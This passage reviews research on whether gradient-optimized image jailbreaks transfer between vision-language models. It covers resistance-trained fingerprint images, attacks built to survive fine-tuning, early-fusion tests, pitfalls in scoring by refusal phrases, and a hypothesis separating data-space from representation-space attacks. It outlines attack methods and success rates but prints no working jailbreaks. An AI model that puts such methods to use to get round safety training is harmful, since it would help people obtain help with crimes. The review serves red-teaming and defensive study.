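Some of the best evidence comes from research on copyright. A developer who suspects that someone has fine-tuned its open VLM without permission needs a test that only requires querying the suspect model. One idea is to optimize an image so that the original model answers a particular question with an odd fixed phrase, then see whether the suspect model gives the same answer. Researchers make these images with the same kind of gradient-based optimization as image jailbreaks, though the images are not jailbreaks themselves, and they are useful only if they transfer to fine-tuned versions of the original model.

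Ordinary adversarial images mostly fail on fine-tuned versions of the model they were optimized against. In *Tracking the Copyright of Large Vision-Language Models through Parameter Learning Adversarial Images*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 test queries from 200 photographs and five question-and-answer pairs, such as a question about copyright with the target answer "ICLR Conference". They optimized the images against LLaVA 1.5 and fine-tuned that model on six datasets, covering subjects from paintings to molecules. Ordinary images produced the target answer on average 2% of the time after full fine-tuning and 3% after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights.

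The same team did much better by changing how they made the images. While they optimized an image to produce the phrase, they also updated a copy of the model to resist the image, so the image had to keep working as the weights changed. These images produced the phrase 52% of the time after full fine-tuning and 55% after LoRA. The rate fell slightly with more epochs of fine-tuning but levelled off after about four.

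Zhao, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *SIF*, repeated this sort of test on LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, a later open VLM from Alibaba, including fine-tuned versions that other people had published. They also tested quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory without further training. The table gives the percentage of queries that produced the chosen phrase.

| Change to the original model | Ordinary images, LLaVA 1.5 | Ordinary images, Qwen2.5-VL | Resistance-trained images, LLaVA 1.5 | Resistance-trained images, Qwen2.5-VL |
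|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | 64 | 81 | 79 | 94 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 31 | 64 | 40 | 76 |
| Fine-tuning (six versions of each) | 0 to 7 | 3 to 51 | 0 to 49 | 14 to 79 |

The quantization rows show how fragile these images are. A model rounded to 4 bits has the same training as the original and behaves nearly the same way, yet ordinary images still failed on the 4-bit version of LLaVA 69% of the time.

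Transfer to fine-tuned versions also varied a great deal. The ordinary images for Qwen2.5-VL worked 51% of the time on a public version tuned on abstract visual puzzles, but only 5% of the time on one tuned to operate graphical interfaces. All of these models started from the original's weights, so a common origin is a weak predictor of how well an image will transfer. The amount and kind of later training must matter too, but Zhao and colleagues don't measure how far each model moved from the original.

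These tests may understate how well a jailbreak would transfer. The model had to give one specific phrase or an equivalent, while many different replies would count as a successful jailbreak. The researchers also kept the changes to the photographs faint, though a malicious user wouldn't have to. But the tests may also overstate transfer, because nobody had trained these models to refuse to say "ICLR Conference".

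#### Jailbreak images

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested actual jailbreaks in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*. They optimized images against two sizes of Qwen2-VL, the predecessor of Qwen2.5-VL. They fine-tuned each model in four ways, training different parts of it each time, on about 4,000 examples meant to improve safety. They then tried the images on the fine-tuned models with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench.

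Their own method builds on the finding that attacks optimized on ensembles of near-copies transfer well. An attacker who has only the public model has no near-copies, so the method imitates them by adding fresh random noise to the vision backbone's weights throughout the optimization. It also adds an instruction to the typed request to steer the model towards the intended reply. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The ranges for ordinary images cover four limits on how visible the changes could be.

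| Parts fine-tuned | 2B, ordinary images | 2B, new method | 7B, ordinary images | 7B, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 27 to 52 | 99 | 41 to 71 | 93 |
| Language model and connector | 24 to 47 | 99 | 43 to 65 | 93 |
| Language model and vision backbone | 0 | 97 | 0 | 89 |
| Everything | 0 | 96 | 0 | 87 |

Ordinary images transferred fairly well as long as the vision backbone stayed frozen. Fine-tuning the connector made little difference, but the connector could still affect transfer. The fine-tuned connectors all started from the same trained weights and were trained on only a few thousand new examples, so they probably changed little. The two-stage Prismatic model's connector started from different weights, which is a much larger change.

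Once fine-tuning included the vision backbone, ordinary images stopped working entirely. The experiments on the nine Prismatic models couldn't have shown this, because all nine had the same frozen backbone. Changes to the backbone can therefore break transfer, as changes to the connector can, and a change anywhere between the pixels and the language model may be enough.

The bottom row also shows that how similar two models must be for a jailbreak to transfer depends partly on how the attacker made the image. Between the public Qwen2-VL and its fully fine-tuned version, the success rate is 0% with ordinary jailbreak images and at least 87% with the new method.

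Wang, Wang and colleagues calculated their high percentages by counting an attack as successful if the reply opened with a set phrase of agreement and contained no standard words of refusal. A reply could pass this test without giving any useful help. Claude's ratings in the Prismatic experiments used a stricter standard, so the two sets of numbers aren't comparable.

The strict wording of the test can also hide transfer. In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned only the language model of the 7B version, on 205,000 general-purpose examples. With no attack, the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse rose from 0.4% to 45%. Ordinary images got the set phrase only 4% to 35% of the time, but the model failed to refuse 76% to 91% of requests with them. The team attributed most of this to the general loss of safety caused by fine-tuning. That explains the 45% without an attack,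 but the images seem to account for the rest. Some of these replies may have been irrelevant or nonsensical, so it's hard to say how many were real jailbreaks.

The added instruction also accounts for part of the new method's success. On the fully fine-tuned 7B model with safety training, the complete method succeeded 87% of the time. The rate fell to 18% without the instruction and to 2% without the noise in the weights, the same rate as using the instruction with no optimized image. Most of the 87% therefore depends on combining the instruction with the noise.

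An image could still have a large effect without the instruction. The team gave the same model 1,225 text openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations, and used an automatic classifier to check what it wrote for toxicity. The model wrote something toxic in 15% of cases with no attack, in 8% to 11% with ordinary images, and in 58% with an image from the new method. This is clear evidence that an image made on a public model can change the behaviour of a version in which every part has since been retrained, although toxic text isn't the same as useful help with a crime.

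#### Beyond fine-tuned versions

Even images made to survive fine-tuning transfer poorly beyond fine-tuned versions of the original model. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that theirs transferred poorly from Qwen2-VL to its direct successor, Qwen2.5-VL, and to OpenAI's closed GPT-4o. In the copyright tests by Zhao and colleagues, such images made for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 produced the chosen phrase on the 13-billion-parameter version only 0.5% of the time. Images made for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL never worked on the 3-billion-parameter version.

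*Mosaic* (2026), which proposes an attack on closed VLMs, found in preliminary tests that optimized inputs worked substantially better when the target belonged to the same family as the model they were optimized on. Even if this holds on average, it may not predict transfer between a particular pair, because models in the same family can have separately trained weights. LLaVA 1.5's two sizes do not share weights, and neither do successive generations of Qwen, whereas a fine-tuned copy inherits the original model's weights.

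## Do other experiments agree?

In most other experiments, image jailbreaks also rarely worked on held-out models. A separate team got this result with early-fusion models, and three smaller studies of adapter-based VLMs found no transfer or weak effects. One paper reported strong transfer, but its authors didn't measure how often the held-out models complied without the attack.

### Early-fusion models

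Rando and colleagues, at Meta and ETH Zurich, released their results in October 2024, three months after Schaeffer and colleagues released theirs. They attacked the 7-billion-parameter version of Chameleon, then the only early-fusion family with public weights. Chameleon rounds image vectors, which blocks gradients, so they used a small network that approximates the rounding with a smooth function.

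The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests. Each image was optimized on up to 20 of these and tested on the other 80, with no limit on how strange the image could look. One judge model decided whether a reply was unsafe, and another decided whether it was a refusal. With the best image, Chameleon-7B gave unsafe replies to 72.5% of the unseen requests, up from 2.5% without an attack.

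The team then tried six of these images on two held-out models, Chameleon-30B and LLaVA-1.6 (an adapter-based VLM built on Llama 3). They also tried three GCG text strings they had optimized on Chameleon-7B using 1, 10 or 20 requests. The table gives the percentage of the 80 requests that succeeded.

| Attack, optimized on Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
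| None | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Six images | 27.5 to 72.5 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| GCG, 1 request | 17.5 | 2.5 | 21.3 |
| GCG, 10 requests | 50.0 | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| GCG, 20 requests | 46.3 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The rise from 8.8% to 10.0% on LLaVA-1.6 is a difference of one request out of 80, from 7 to 8. The count was 8 for each of the six images. A difference this small could easily be chance, so it isn't evidence of transfer.

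The zeros for Chameleon-30B don't prove that the images never work on it. Suppose an image really succeeds on 3.7% of requests like these. The chance of seeing no successes in 80 tries is then

$$(1 - 0.037)^{80} \approx 0.05$$

A result of 0 out of 80 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, which would still be far below the 72.5% on the attacked model.

The GCG results are erratic. One string worked on 33 of the 80 requests on LLaVA-1.6, while another worked on 6, one fewer than with no attack. The weaker string had done nearly as well as the stronger one on Chameleon-7B, so success on the attacked model predicted transfer poorly. Still, the 33 successes show that an attack made on Chameleon-7B could get past LLaVA-1.6's defences, which none of the images did.

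Chameleon-30B is a less informative target because no attack worked well on it. It refused 98.8% of the requests without an attack, and the best GCG string succeeded on only 5 requests. Rando and colleagues describe the Chameleon models as overly safe because these models often refuse harmless requests too. The images may have failed on Chameleon-30B partly because it is hard to jailbreak by any method, whereas the Prismatic models already complied some of the time.

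The 72.5% figure also needs a caveat, because it was apparently measured with the smooth network still in place. The team built two versions of this network, one whose vectors go straight into the language model and one that produces a blend of existing image tokens. The 72.5% came from the first version. When the team switched the ordinary rounding back on, images made with that version failed even on Chameleon-7B, where their success rate fell from 70% to 0% in a test with a separate image for each request. It's hardly surprising that they also fail on other models.

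Images made with the second version are better evidence. With ordinary rounding and a separate image for each request, they still worked on 38 of the 80 requests on Chameleon-7B. They worked on none on Chameleon-30B and again on 8 on LLaVA-1.6. The two sizes of Chameleon probably share an image tokenizer. If so, both receive the same tokens from a given image, but the images jailbreak only the 7B model. Transfer failed in a similar way between Prismatic models that share a frozen copy of CLIP.

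Because this team used a different architecture, different requests and different judges, a fault in one study probably doesn't explain both results. But they attacked only one model at a time and tested only two held-out models, so they confirmed only the basic finding, not the one about ensembles.

### Earlier tests on adapter-based models

The earliest direct test of an ensemble was also a failure. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, optimized an image to make a VLM write one fixed sentence, whatever the user typed. This isn't a jailbreak, but it uses the same kind of optimization. (Two members of the team, Luke Bailey and Scott Emmons, later worked on the study by Schaeffer and colleagues, so the two studies aren't fully independent.)

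An image optimized on LLaVA never produced the sentence on BLIP-2, an older VLM, and an image optimized on BLIP-2 never produced it on LLaVA. An image optimized on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together worked 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but still 0% on BLIP-2. The team had tried several settings and kept the run with the lowest loss on BLIP-2, which should have favoured transfer. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP also have the same vision backbone, according to Schaeffer and colleagues' table of models.

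Despite the 0% result, the optimization had a small effect on BLIP-2, where the loss fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If this is an average per token, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from about 0.7% to between 2% and 5%. That is far too low to produce a whole sentence, and Bailey and colleagues counted only exact matches. They suggested that a larger ensemble might transfer better.

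Qi and colleagues found clearer effects on held-out models, but they measured toxic language. The later toxicity test on a fine-tuned Qwen2-VL used the same 1,225 text openings. The table gives the percentage of outputs that an automatic classifier flagged as toxic.

| Model the image was optimized on | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 17.9 |
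| InstructBLIP | 52.4 | 61.3 | 20.6 |
| LLaVA | 44.8 | 46.5 | 52.3 |

The images raised toxicity on held-out models by 8.7 to 23.3 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain these rises, since the standard error with 1,225 openings is only about 1.4 points. Qi and colleagues reported only the strongest of four images for each pair of models, which inflates the numbers a little but can't explain rises this large. The biggest rise was between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which both add vision to the same frozen language model, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna.

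So an image can affect a model it was never optimized against. But the team optimized these images on hateful sentences and then tested them on openings that invite hateful continuations. That task is much closer to what the images were optimized for than answering harmful requests is. Schaeffer and colleagues accept the rise in toxicity but describe it as only partial evidence of transfer.

In *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) later tested whether the effect extends to harmful requests. They ran the attacks from both earlier papers on a smaller MiniGPT-4, built on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, and made three images with each method. They then tried the images on five other VLMs with 1,445 harmful questions. The table gives the percentage of replies that Llama-Guard, the predecessor of LlamaGuard 2, marked as unsafe.

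| Model | No attack | Images optimized for hateful text | Images optimized for compliant replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (attacked) | 9.7 | 29.9 to 36.0 | 28.9 to 52.4 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 17.9 | 15.8 to 16.8 | 16.4 to 17.1 |
| Fuyu | 8.7 | 6.0 to 6.8 | 5.6 to 6.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.4 | 2.3 to 2.9 | 2.1 to 2.9 |
| CogVLM | 7.0 | 7.7 to 9.7 | 7.8 to 8.4 |
| GPT-4V | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.1 | 0.0 |

On LLaVA 1.5 and Fuyu, all six images gave a lower rate than no attack. CogVLM is the only held-out model on which all six raised the rate, by 0.8 to 2.7 points. That increase might be real, but it's very small compared with the rise on MiniGPT-4.

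These results don't fit well with the toxicity results. Images optimized on MiniGPT-4 had made LLaVA's continuations more toxic, but similar images didn't make LLaVA 1.5 answer harmful questions more often. The toxicity test used larger versions of the models, and its LLaVA was built on Llama 2 Chat, but a rise in toxicity still seems to be a poor guide to whether an image will jailbreak a model.

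Chen and colleagues also tested pictures that contained the harmful question as written text, a method that needs no gradients. These pictures raised the unsafe rate on all four open held-out models, including from 8.7% to 34.9% on Fuyu and from 2.4% to 14.5% on Qwen-VL-Chat. The test could therefore detect successful attacks on these models, but the optimized images were not successful.

They suggested that GPT-4V resisted the optimized images because the harmful question was still visible in the typed text. This can't be the whole explanation for the other models, because MiniGPT-4 could read the question too, and the same images made it comply.

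### How scoring can create apparent transfer

Chen and colleagues also scored every reply by looking for stock refusal phrases, such as an apology. Under this rule, any reply without one of the listed phrases counts as a successful attack. The table compares results under the two rules, in percent. "Limited" images stay close to an ordinary picture, while "unlimited" images can look like anything.

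| Model | No attack, refusal phrases | Limited images, refusal phrases | Unlimited images, refusal phrases | No attack, Llama-Guard | All images, Llama-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 74 | 69 to 70 | 70 to 71 | 18 | 16 to 17 |
| Fuyu | 100 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 6 to 7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 23 | 41 to 43 | 23 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| CogVLM | 73 | 74 to 77 | 76 to 77 | 7 | 8 to 10 |
| GPT-4V | 9 | 5 to 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

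Fuyu almost never uses refusal phrases, whether or not there is an attack. Someone who searched for those phrases and tested only the optimized images, with no baseline, would find a success rate of almost 100% on this held-out model. That would look like perfect transfer, but Llama-Guard classified few of Fuyu's replies as unsafe.

Comparing against a baseline isn't always enough. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the limited images raised the share of answers without refusal phrases from 23% to more than 41%. With 1,445 questions, this can't be chance, and a researcher who used only this measure would reasonably report transfer. The model was refusing less often, but Llama-Guard's ratings showed no meaningful change in how often its answers were unsafe.

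Perhaps Qwen-VL-Chat was describing the picture and ignoring the question. Only the limited images, which still look like ordinary pictures, had this effect, even though an attacker has more freedom with the unlimited ones. If the model was describing what it saw, the original picture would have had the same effect without optimization. The no-attack baseline can't test this because Chen and colleagues gave the models only the question, with no image. A better baseline would use the same picture before optimization, as Schaeffer and colleagues did.

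Llama-Guard makes mistakes, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that its successor does too. But Llama-Guard registered a large rise on MiniGPT-4, so it was sensitive enough to detect a successful attack.

In jailbreak research, models often give replies that avoid a refusal without being useful. When Bailey and colleagues attacked LLaVA directly and judged the replies by hand, images with limited changes succeeded up to 92% of the time, but an image with unlimited changes succeeded only 64% of the time. They suspected that the unlimited image had overfit to the target replies, so the model produced the expected agreement and then didn't answer the question. A search for refusal phrases would have missed those failures. Chen, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *JPS* that researchers have concentrated on raising success rates and often overlooked whether the replies would serve an attacker's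 purpose. They propose a separate measure for that.

### The paper that reported strong transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues list four earlier papers as reporting that adversarial images transfer between VLMs. In three of them, the researchers were at least partly pursuing goals other than jailbreaking, such as making a model misdescribe a picture. The fourth is entirely about jailbreaks, and its results directly conflict with those of Schaeffer and colleagues.

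In *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024), Niu, Ren and colleagues optimized images against an ensemble of three versions of MiniGPT-4. They used 25 requests from AdvBench for the optimization and 100 others for testing. They tried the images on four held-out VLMs and reported success rates of 59% on mPLUG-Owl2, 59% on MiniGPT-v2, 33% on InstructBLIP and 28% on LLaVA.

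In these figures, a request counts as a success if either of two images worked. The table also gives the averages for the two images and the share of requests that got a direct harmful answer. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | mPLUG-Owl2 | MiniGPT-v2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either image, all successes | 59 | 59 | 33 | 28 |
| Either image, direct answers only | 59 | 25 | 6 | 28 |
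| Average of two images, all successes | 42 | 30 | 19 | 21 |
| Average of two images, direct answers only | 42 | 13 | 6 | 21 |

Schaeffer and colleagues were not sure why their results differed from these, but they suggested several reasons. Their paper supports some of them better than others.

#### Scoring by refusal phrases

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the earlier team counted any reply as a success unless it began with a stock refusal, so nonsense would count too. Niu and colleagues describe a stricter rule, under which a reply fails if it is a refusal or irrelevant to the request. They also sort the successes into three types, which a list of refusal phrases couldn't do.

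The published description doesn't support this objection, but the objection could still be right if the team's code did something different from what they wrote. Schaeffer and colleagues complain that some papers in this field misreport their methods and that only the code reveals it, but they don't say whether they mean this paper. Niu and colleagues also don't say whether people or a program judged the replies.

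#### Loose criteria for success

Only one of the three types of success is a direct harmful answer. The second type partly addresses the request and partly describes a harmful image. The third repeats or rephrases the request and adds little information. Most replies of this type would have received a low harmful-yet-helpful score in the study by Schaeffer and colleagues.

This objection is correct, but it matters for only two of the four models. Counting only direct answers lowers the rate from 33% to 6% on InstructBLIP and from 59% to 25% on MiniGPT-v2. LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl2 never gave replies of the other two types, so their rates don't change. Niu and colleagues promise examples of each type in an appendix, but Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't find any there, which makes the sorting hard to check.

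The breakdown is also inconsistent. On MiniGPT-v2, replies of the second type average 1% for the two images, so both images together could have produced at most 2%, but the combined figure is 15%. On InstructBLIP the average is 3%, which allows at most 6%, but the combined figure is 17%. Either the table contains errors or "average" means something else, such as a single new image made by averaging the two. The split between direct and indirect answers is therefore uncertain for the two models where it matters.

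#### Missing baselines

The most damaging objection is that Niu and colleagues give no success rates for the held-out models without the attack. They show a model refusing when given a normal picture, but one example can't establish a rate.

LLaVA's average rate of 21% may be no higher than its baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues saw baselines of around 25% across their models, including a copy of LLaVA 1.5, and Chen and colleagues measured 18% for LLaVA 1.5 with different questions and a different judge. These baselines suggest that the images had little or no effect.

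Counting the better of two images makes this worse. Suppose a model complies with a quarter of requests at random, and the images have no effect. The chance that at least one of two tries succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.25)^2 \approx 0.44$$

This is the extreme case, because in practice a model refuses some requests every time. But it means a combined rate of 40% could occur with no transfer, and we could only tell by comparing it with a baseline scored the same way.

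#### Sampling noise

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that many of the reported differences are about 5 percentage points, while their own scores varied by about 10 points in either direction without any attack. This is a fair criticism of the claim that larger ensembles transfer better. Going from two attacked models to three raised the rates by 6 points on mPLUG-Owl2, 7 on MiniGPT-v2, and 1 each on InstructBLIP and LLaVA. With 100 test requests, differences this small can easily arise by chance.

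Noise is a weaker objection to the main result. If mPLUG-Owl2's baseline were 25%, its score of 59% would be well outside random variation.

#### Harmful starting images

Another suggestion was that the team started from pictures of harmful objects, such as a grenade, and asked about a related topic. A model that only described the picture might be scored as giving a harmful answer.

Niu and colleagues did use pictures like this, but apparently in a different experiment, where they added faint changes to existing photographs. When the changes didn't have to be faint, they describe starting from plain grey, and they say the transfer test used a similar set-up. The objection therefore seems mistaken about the transfer results. Only the second type of success gives it some support, because if the images started as plain grey, it's unclear what "harmful image content" InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2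 could have been describing.

#### An example that works without the image

As a demonstration of transfer, Niu and colleagues show four held-out models responding to a request for political disinformation. In a small experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues gave the same request to LLaVA with no image, and it wrote a very similar article. This suggests that, at least in that example, the image did not cause the answer.

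One example doesn't show what happened on the other 99 requests, and many of these early models would readily write political disinformation. But the example does show why the missing baseline matters, since the team chose it to illustrate transfer.

#### What is left of the claim

The result for mPLUG-Owl2 is the hardest to dismiss. Every reply counted as a success was a direct answer, and the two images had an average success rate of 42%, above the baselines that other researchers measured on other models. The jailbreaks may have transferred, or mPLUG-Owl2 may comply with many of these requests anyway. Testing it on the same 100 requests with a plain grey image, and judging the replies the same way, would show which explanation is right.

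Niu and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to the objections. The lead author's later paper, *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking by Introducing Visual Modality* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, May 2024), came out two months before them and addresses a different problem, using images as a step towards jailbreaking text-only language models.

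## Does the failure lie in the attack or in the models?

Image jailbreaks hardly transfer between VLMs, which is odd because adversarial images can transfer between classifiers and text jailbreaks can transfer between language models. In October 2025, Gupta and colleagues offered the most developed explanation. Rylan Schaeffer, who led the 2024 study, proposed its central hypothesis.

Gupta and colleagues divide attacks by where the attacker makes the change. A data-space attack changes an input that every model receives in the same form, such as a sentence. A representation-space attack changes the vectors that one particular model computes internally. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer, while representation-space attacks don't unless the models' vectors are aligned. Their most doubtful claim is that an image acts like a representation-space attack in an adapter-based VLM, even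 though the attacker only changes pixels.

### Two networks that compute the same function

The claim about representations has a simple mathematical version. Take a network that turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers, its representation. It then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a single output:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Now build a second network by transforming the representation with an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjusting the weights to compensate:

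$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{T} w$$

The two changes cancel, so the networks give the same output for every input:

$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^{T}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w^{T}QQ^{-1}\phi(x) = w\cdot\phi(x) = f(x)$$

A data-space attack replaces $x$ with $x + \delta$. Both networks respond identically to the new input, so the attack transfers perfectly.

A representation-space attack adds $\delta$ to the vector inside the network. This changes the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by

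$$(Q^{T}w)\cdot\delta = w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

The two changes are equal for every $\delta$ only if $Q^{T}w = w$, which means both networks use the same weights. For example, let $w = (1, 0)$ and let $Q$ be a quarter turn. Adding $\delta = (1, 0)$ raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged.

How much of an attack survives in general? If the attacker can add a vector of limited length, the most damaging choice against the first network points in the direction of $w$. Dividing the harm to the second network by the harm to the first gives the transfer ratio:

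$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}} = \cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. A ratio of 1 means the attack works equally well on both networks, and a negative ratio means it pushes the second network in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues then let $Q$ be a random rotation or reflection. $R$ now behaves like one coordinate of an arrow of length 1 that points in a random direction in $H$ dimensions. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/H$ and a typical coordinate is small. The average size of $R$ is

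$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often use vectors of 4,096 numbers. For $H = 4096$, the average is about 0.012, so only 1.2% of the effect survives, and half the time it has the wrong sign. Gupta and colleagues also give an upper limit on the chance of a larger ratio:

$$\Pr(|R| \ge 0.1) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{4095 \times 0.1^{2}}{2}\right) \approx 2.6\times10^{-9}$$

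The chance that even a tenth of the effect survives is therefore below 1 in 100 million.

The part of the result about data-space attacks is true by construction, since two networks that compute the same function must respond identically to any input. It doesn't explain why real models, which compute different functions, share weaknesses. The part about representations is more informative, but it assumes the second network is a randomly rotated copy of the first. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can differ in other ways.

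### Attacks placed inside classifiers and language models

To see whether real networks behave like this, the team trained ten small image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They optimized a single perturbation to make classifiers label 20 pictures from one category as another chosen category. A perturbation to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers they hadn't attacked. A perturbation to the vectors at an inner layer worked on the attacked classifiers but mostly failed on the others. Attacks at the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much.

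The pixel attacks did far better than those of Liu and colleagues, whose images made against a single network almost never produced a chosen label on another. But these ten classifiers were much more alike than Liu's networks, and the perturbations could be large. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the loosest limit on the perturbations would have let the attacker replace the entire picture. Some perturbations may have transferred because they contained recognizable features of the chosen category.

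For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are freely adjustable vectors placed directly before the vectors for the typed request. They optimized each soft prompt against one model, then inserted it into other models with the same vector length. Across eight models, with five attempts at each, the soft prompts rarely worked on any model except the one they were optimized against. They were also unreliable on that model, which the team lists as a limitation.

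Soft prompts did transfer between versions of one model. The team fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved versions during training, for a total of 13 models including the original. Many soft prompts worked as well on the other versions as on the attacked one.

They compared the models' vectors in two ways. Average cosine similarity measures whether two models' vectors for the same input point in the same direction, so it is high only if the models use the same coordinates. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other, and rotating either model's vectors doesn't change it. The table includes the team's measurements of VLMs, which used 100 small photographs and vectors taken just after the connector.

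| Models compared | Average cosine similarity | CKA | Did inserted attacks transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 versions of one Llama 3 model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | consistently |
| Independently developed language models | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 | rarely |
| VLMs, just after the connector | low | high for some groups | yes |

The independent language models fit the two-network result well. Some pairs have nearly the same geometry according to CKA but different coordinates, and the inserted attacks fail. However, the high CKA scores may overstate the similarity, because the formula in the paper's appendix omits CKA's centering step. Without centering, two models can score highly just because each model's vectors all have a large component in common.

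### Tests on vision-language models

The team next checked whether text jailbreaks transfer between VLMs. They took 16 Prismatic VLMs built on safety-trained language models, optimized GCG suffixes against eight different pairs of them, and tested each suffix on the other 14. Success rates on the held-out models ranged from 0% to 100%, even for a single suffix. The attack on every pair transferred to at least some of the other VLMs.

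These results make it hard to argue that Prismatic VLMs resist transferred attacks in general. Image jailbreaks had failed on every held-out model even when Schaeffer and colleagues optimized them against eight VLMs at once. But the VLMs received no image in the text test, so the vision backbone and connector played no part, and the team was in effect attacking only the language models. The suffixes seemed to transfer better to VLMs that shared a language model with the attacked pair. The 16 VLMs were built from a handful of language models, so many of the held-out models were probably closely related to the attacked ones.

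In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues passed an image through the vision backbone and connector, then optimized the resulting vectors, rather than the pixels, directly against the language model. These attacks transferred to other VLMs. The team concludes that the connector stops ordinary image jailbreaks from transferring, and that the language models behind it are similar enough for an attack to carry over.

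This is decent evidence against the connector, but it is hard to reconcile with the alignment hypothesis as they state it. In their abstract, they say the transfer occurs when VLMs are sufficiently aligned just after the connector, yet they found that no pair of VLMs had similar representations of the test photographs there. If the hypothesis were right, an attack inserted at that point should have failed.

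The measurements may capture the wrong kind of similarity. They compare where two connectors place the same photograph, but an inserted attack skips both connectors. Its success depends on whether the two language models respond in the same way to the same vectors. They might well if both started from the same language model, like the 13 versions of Llama 3. The attack would then be much like a soft prompt, and its transfer would be no more surprising than that of soft prompts.

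Nobody could use this attack against a closed VLM, whose users can upload pictures but not insert vectors. There may be no picture that produces the required vectors in the target model, and searching for one with gradients would require white-box access.

### Why would pixels count as a representation?

Apart from resizing, two VLMs receive the same pixels from an image, just as they receive the same text from a sentence. By the team's definition, an image jailbreak therefore looks like a data-space attack and should be able to transfer.

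Gupta and colleagues reply that text is the real data for a VLM, and they compare visual input to an implant that changes activity in a human brain. The retitled 2026 conference version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, gives a more concrete reason. Text enters through a shared tokenizer with a fixed set of tokens, while images pass through a continuous connector that differs in each model.

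Text also goes through model-specific processing, so the contrast with images is weaker than it sounds. Llama, Gemma and Mistral models have different tokenizers, and each has its own table of token vectors. A bigger problem for the argument is that model-specific processing can't be enough to prevent transfer. Pixel attacks transferred between the team's ten image classifiers, even though each classifier processed pixels with its own weights from the first layer onward.

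The two-network result doesn't help here either, because a rotation wouldn't stop an image jailbreak. Suppose two VLMs have the same frozen vision backbone, which turns an image into a vector $v$. Suppose also that the second VLM is a rotated copy of the first, including its connector. If the first connector is a matrix $A$, the second is $Q^{-1}A$, and the second VLM's response to the image is

$$(Q^{T}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}Av) = w\cdot(Av)$$

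The second VLM's response is the same as the first's, so the image transfers perfectly. In the original derivation, the attacker inserts the same vector into both networks after the point where they diverge. An image enters before that point, and each connector converts it into the coordinates of its own language model. If an image jailbreak fails to transfer, the two VLMs must therefore differ by more than a rotation, at least in how they process that image.

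The connectors gave dissimilar vectors for ordinary photographs, yet VLMs mostly give similar descriptions of what those photographs show. Low similarity after the connector therefore does not rule out two models responding to a picture in the same way.

The argument would be more convincing if it were based on training. Nothing in training makes different VLMs process the strange vectors from an optimized image in the same way, whereas a text attack, however odd, consists of real tokens that appeared many times in the language model's training data. On this view, image jailbreaks fail to transfer because they rely on inputs that training never covered, and the difference between data and representations matters much less.

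This would also explain why other pixel attacks transfer well. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made faint changes to photographs so that models would describe a different scene. They optimized the changes only on CLIP models, but the images fooled ten frontier commercial systems 77% of the time on average. Their method pushes a photograph towards the features of a real scene, and any good VLM has learned to recognize such features. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a similar effect in classifiers. Changing a picture's pixels so that the classifier's internal features matched those for another picture improved targeted transfer by more than 30% over the leading methods. So an attacker can target a model's representations and still get good transfer, as long as the attack changes the pixels and imitates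 something real.

Gupta and colleagues accept that some adversarial images transfer between VLMs, and they list three ways those images differ from the ones that failed. Some contain meaningful content, some provoke toxic language without making the model follow harmful instructions, and some aim at one particular output instead of working across many requests. Gupta and colleagues don't know which difference matters. They suggest that a universal jailbreak is such a demanding goal that it makes an image brittle and therefore "more representation-space like". But if that category depends on what the attacker wants to achieve, we can no longer use it to predict which images will transfer.

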